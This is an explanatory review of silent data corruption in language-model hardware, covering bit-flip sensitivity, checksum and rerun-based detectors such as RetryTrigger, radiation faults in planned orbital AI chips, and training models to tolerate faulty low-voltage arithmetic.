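*Not All Errors Are Equal* also found the end of the network most sensitive, because few later layers remain to absorb an error. Within a block, the most sensitive layer was the one that compresses a long list of values back into a shorter one. Chai and colleagues found the first layer of one model highly vulnerable, but in *Not All Errors Are Equal* accuracy hardly depended on which early or middle block the fault hit. The two studies used different models and measures, so designers should test their own model rather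 than rely on either result.

The harm from a fault also depended on when it occurred. On multiple-choice questions, calculation faults did the most harm while the model was producing its first token, which often decided the answer. In longer answers, a few tokens mattered far more than the others, probably those that carried a number or a step of the reasoning. Chai and colleagues also compared tasks and found arithmetic problems fairly robust. However, because fault injection was slow, they used only one question or passage per task, so the comparison is weak evidence about whole tasks.

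Neither study covers errors in the running sums of compressed models, which are an important weak point. A model with 8-bit weights multiplies 8-bit numbers but adds up the products in a 32-bit register. Flipping a high bit in that register can change the sum by about a billion, while a single product is at most about 16,000. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports that one such flip changed the text of 85 percent of the answers that a medical model had otherwise got right. Memory check bits cannot catch this error because it arises in the arithmetic.

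### Checks that cost less than a second run

A checksum can detect such errors. Because the weights never change, the system can add them up in advance. The check then requires about as much multiplication as one more output, or 0.02 percent extra for a layer with 4,096 outputs, plus the work of adding up the results. The selective version in *Not All Errors Are Equal* covers only the layers that output no more values than they take in. It prevented 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy loss while protecting less than a third of the matrix multiplication.

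With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even without a fault, so the system needs a tolerance. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) describes a circuit that records the size and frequency of errors and triggers a recalculation only when the combination would noticeably damage the model's output.

An even simpler check uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the product of two lists of numbers can never exceed the product of their lengths:

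|u · v| ≤ ‖u‖ ‖v‖

For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, −3), both lengths are 5, so any result above 25 must be wrong. But the correct result is 0, and a fault that changes it to 20 passes the check. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) tests this method for language models and acknowledges that the limit can be far too high. The check should still catch the enormous values that flipped exponent bits produce.

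Results on detecting faults during training are mixed. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), a detector that triggered a recalculation kept the final prediction error close to that of fault-free training. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, it lengthened each training step from 11.61 to 11.68 seconds. The injected flips were in bits with a large effect, which makes them easier to detect, and no further faults occurred during the recalculation. By contrast, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that checksums did not detect silent corruption reliably. It suggests adding one machine that repeats the work of a different training machine at each step and compares the results. With 100 machines, this would add 1 percent to the hardware and check each machine once every 100 steps.

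*Not All Errors Are Equal* applies the same idea to the first token of an answer. The model generates that token twice and starts over if the two differ. This caught 82 percent of the harmful faults injected before or during the first token and lengthened the wait for that token by only 3.4 percent. The added wait is short because the second attempt reuses the key-value cache from the first. However, if a fault corrupts the cache, both attempts produce the same wrong token and the fault is missed. Adding a third attempt and a vote would avoid the restart, but would miss the same faults if it used the same cache.

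### A detector that decides when to rerun

*RetryTrigger* (Jiao and Yu, 2026) checks the model's output for signs of a fault. It uses a set of decision trees with 11 measurements, such as the probability of the most likely token, its lead over the next one, and the time the calculation took. If the measurements look abnormal together, the system discards the answer and runs the model once more. It accepts the second answer without further checks, which limits the delay.

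Jiao and Yu trained a separate detector for each of seven models, using runs with and without injected faults. They then flipped one bit in the output of a randomly chosen layer and counted the corrupted answers. For generated text, people checked the answers that differed, so that harmless changes in wording did not count as corruption.

| Model and task | Corrupted answers without protection | With detection and one rerun |
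|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, judging sentiment | 1.60% | 0.09% |
| BioMedBERT, filling in medical terms | 2.36% | 0.28% |
| T5-Small, translation | 3.00% | 0.14% |
| MiniMind, answering questions | 3.60% | 0.18% |
| Opt, completing text | 4.50% | 0.26% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.5 billion weights, writing code | 5.65% | 0.41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights, writing code | 7.00% | 0.63% |

On average, the method removed 93 percent of silent corruptions and repeated about 4 percent of runs. When two bits flipped in the same value, it removed 90 percent. Three full runs with a vote would correct every fault that affects only one run, but they would add 200 percent to the work.

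The method should do better in normal use than in these tests. Jiao and Yu attribute most of the remaining errors to faults during the rerun, and the figures support this. For the larger Qwen model, the detector missed 1.5 percent of the corrupted samples in a separate test. If 7 percent of the reruns were also corrupted, about 8.4 percent of the original errors would remain, close to the 9 percent observed. In normal use, a second fault right after the first would be extremely rare, so almost all the remaining errors would be those the detector missed.

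False alarms could become a bigger problem. The same detector wrongly flagged about 0.02 percent of correct samples. If it judges every token separately and its false alarms are independent, a 500-token answer has roughly a 10 percent chance of an unnecessary rerun. Judging the whole answer at the end avoids this accumulation, and Jiao and Yu found that it worked about as well, because most harmful faults produced infinite or invalid numbers that were easy to recognize even in an average. The method is therefore less proven against faults that turn one plausible answer into another. It also cannot correct damaged weights, which Jiao and Yu did not test.

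### AI chips in orbit

Triple modular redundancy has traditionally been used in spacecraft, but Google's plan for data centres in orbit does not triplicate its AI chips. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) describe running a language-model workload on one of Google's Trillium chips in a proton beam. They expect a dose of about 150 rad a year in the planned orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium. The table converts their measurements to that dose.

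| Event | Dose per event | Expected frequency in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent corruption of a result | 17 rad | about 9 a year |
| Memory error that the check bits detect but cannot correct | 44 rad | about 3 a year |
| Crash caused by the host computer's processor | 450 rad | one in 3 years |

At one answer per second, silent corruption would affect about one answer in 3 million, a rate that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider probably acceptable. They rely on error-correcting codes for memory and on spare chips to replace broken ones. The codes do not help with the silent errors, most of which came from the chip's logic and on-chip memory.

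They leave open whether this is good enough for training. A thousand chips would have about one silent corruption an hour, and a single corruption could affect the whole training run if the chips exchange results at every step. Triplicating every chip would triple the power and cooling needed in orbit, so recalculating suspicious steps is much more attractive.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) also favours error-correcting codes or detection and recovery. It rejects radiation-hardened chips because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) still recommends replicating critical calculations, and adjusting the amount of replication and scrubbing to the radiation along the orbit. This seems a sensible compromise, since a satellite's control decisions need far less computing than its language model and are much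 harder to repeat.

### Training on faulty arithmetic

Rerunning works only if most runs are free of faults. Some engineers would accept far more errors to save energy. The energy needed to switch a logic gate is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage saves three quarters of the energy but makes the gates less reliable. On a chip running at such a reduced voltage, every run, including any rerun, may contain thousands of errors.

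McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, therefore trained language models to work despite constant faults. They assumed a chip that detects its own errors by calculating with remainders. For example, 17 × 23 = 391. Dividing 17 and 23 by 7 leaves remainders of 3 and 2, so dividing 391 by 7 should leave 3 × 2 = 6, and it does. If one flipped bit turns 391 into 455, the remainder is 0 instead of 6, which reveals the error. Flipping one bit always changes a whole number by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 7, so this check catches every such flip.

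The chip runs this check after every four multiplications. If the check fails, the chip drops those four products and continues from the previous subtotal. Suppose the subtotal is 30 and the next four products should add 12, but a fault makes them add 5,000. The chip keeps 30, so the result is 12 too low instead of 4,988 too high. An error of any size is thus reduced to a missing contribution, which a network can learn to tolerate. In McCourt and colleagues' example, detecting errors adds only a few percent to the circuitry, while correcting them in hardware could take more circuitry than the multiplication itself.

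McCourt and colleagues simulated these faults on ordinary processors. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 7.9 million to 930 million weights, and dropped each block of four products with probability p. They tried 17 values of p from 0 to 0.2, with new random faults in every pass, and used 40,000 hours of processor time. Even when p is 0.01, a sum of 1,024 products loses two or three of its 256 blocks on average, and only about 8 percent of such sums remain intact.

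Models trained without faults performed poorly when faults were introduced, and at high fault rates more training data could make them worse. The faults made their predictions more random, which rescaling the scores could partly correct, but also changed the ranking of candidate tokens. Models trained with faults performed almost as well as they did without them until the fault rate exceeded the one used in training. An existing model therefore cannot be moved unchanged to a chip that produces such faults, and training a new one for it takes more data, especially at high fault rates.

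### How much of the model does useful work

To measure the effect of the faults, McCourt and colleagues compared each model with one that trains and runs on perfect hardware. A model's useful capacity is η/N, where N is the number of weights in the model with faults and η is the number a fault-free model needs to predict text equally well. If a model with 900 million weights does only as well as a fault-free one with 450 million, its useful capacity is 0.5, and half of its weights are in effect used to compensate for errors.

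A language model's prediction error L falls in a regular way as the model grows. With unlimited training data, the results fit the formula

L = E + exp(α₀ − α₁n − α₂n²)

where n = ln(N/N₀), N₀ is 40 million weights, and E is an error that no model can avoid. Without faults, α₂ is zero. With faults, α₁ is smaller and α₂ is positive. The part of the error above E shrinks with n at a relative rate of α₁ + 2α₂n, so a model with faults at first gains less from growing than a fault-free one, but its gains speed up as it gets larger.

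Setting the two models' errors equal, with the same E, gives

ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²

Here c₁ = 1 − α₁(p)/α₁(0), c₂ = α₂(p)/α₁(0) and c₀ = (α₀(p) − α₀(0))/α₁(0). The useful capacity is lowest at n = c₁/(2c₂), the size at which models with and without faults gain equally from growing. The model with faults falls further behind as it grows toward that size, then catches up as it grows beyond it.

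The following values are invented to show the shape of the curve, with c₀ = 0.5, c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.05.

| Weights in the model | Useful capacity by the formula |
|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.95 |
| 40 million | 0.61 |
| 296 million | 0.50 |
| 1 billion | 0.53 |
| 10 billion | 0.92 |
| 100 billion | 2.7 |

The last value makes no sense, because it would mean that faults made a model nearly three times as useful. The recovery must therefore level off, but the formula cannot show where.

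### Repetition and good codes

McCourt and colleagues interpret the recovery as a sign that the models learn something better than repetition. If the protection came from keeping copies of each value, a model's useful capacity should decline steadily with size. A larger calculation can fail in more places, so each value must be more reliable, which takes more copies.

Suppose each copy is wrong with probability 0.01, and the whole system may contain at most 0.1 wrong values on average after majority voting.

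| Values to protect | Copies of each | Useful share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 20% |
| 1 million | 9 | 11% |
| 1 billion | 13 | 8% |
| 1 trillion | 17 | 6% |

The useful share keeps shrinking towards zero. In coding theory, a "good" code avoids this by protecting many values together, with a proportion of extra bits that stays fixed however long the block is.

Good codes work because the share of wrong bits is more predictable in a long block than in a short one. If 1 percent of bits are wrong on average and a code can correct errors in up to 2 percent of a block's bits, a block of 100 bits exceeds that limit about 8 percent of the time. A block of 1,000 bits exceeds it only about 0.15 percent of the time, and for 10,000 bits the chance is below 10⁻¹⁶. Some codes with this ability add only about a third to a long block, whatever its length.

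Protecting stored bits this way is routine, but calculating with encoded values is much harder. McCourt and colleagues point to the brain's grid cells, which represent an animal's position in several overlapping patterns, so that an error in one pattern conflicts with the others. They suspect that language models learn a similar code. They also conjecture that below some fault rate, the useful capacity stays above a fixed level at any size. That rate would correspond to von Neumann's threshold for unreliable components.

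The evidence for a code is indirect. McCourt and colleagues infer it from the shape of the curve and have not found one in the models' weights, which they have published for others to examine. The evidence for the recovery is stronger, since it also appears in the data without the new formula, and the usual formula without α₂ fits poorly. But the recovery describes how the largest models would perform with unlimited training data, and those models were trained on the least data for their size. The six largest sizes saw at most 20 tokens per weight, whereas the smaller ones saw up to 320. The result therefore depends on a correct estimate of how much the large models would have gained from more data.

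A model trained to tolerate faults could need less hardware and energy than three copies of an ordinary one. Triplication leaves at most a third of the hardware for useful work, even with perfect voters. Suppose a chip at half the usual voltage uses a quarter of the energy per operation. Triplication would raise the total to three quarters of the original energy. A fault-tolerant model with a useful capacity of 0.5 would have to be twice as large, so it would use half the original energy. However, training does not restore the exact result as triplication does, so it is unsuitable where every bit has to be right.

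### What the simulations leave out

The simulated chip is probably easier to protect from faults than a real one would be. Its faults are independent, its checks catch every error, and its stored weights stay intact. A real circuit at low voltage may have weak spots that fail repeatedly, and the remainder check misses any error that is a multiple of 7. McCourt and colleagues' results provide little evidence about a chip that does not detect its errors, because a single very large value could still ruin the output.

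McCourt and colleagues also kept several operations free of faults, including the normalization layers and the output layer. The matrix multiplications, which did have faults, account for more than 99 percent of the arithmetic in large models, so a small reliable circuit could handle the rest. But the design still depends on a reliable last stage, as von Neumann's did, and Chai and colleagues found the output layer to be the most vulnerable component.

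The largest model had fewer than a billion weights, about a seventy-fifth the size of the 70-billion-weight model. Its prediction error was still well above the unavoidable part E. If faults raise E even slightly, a fault-free model of finite size will match the best that any model with faults can do. Beyond that point, η stops growing as N increases, and the useful capacity falls towards zero. McCourt and colleagues could not measure whether faults change E. They estimate that a test with about 100 billion weights would take 10²⁶ operations and 100 million hours of processor time, 2,500 times as much as their experiments.
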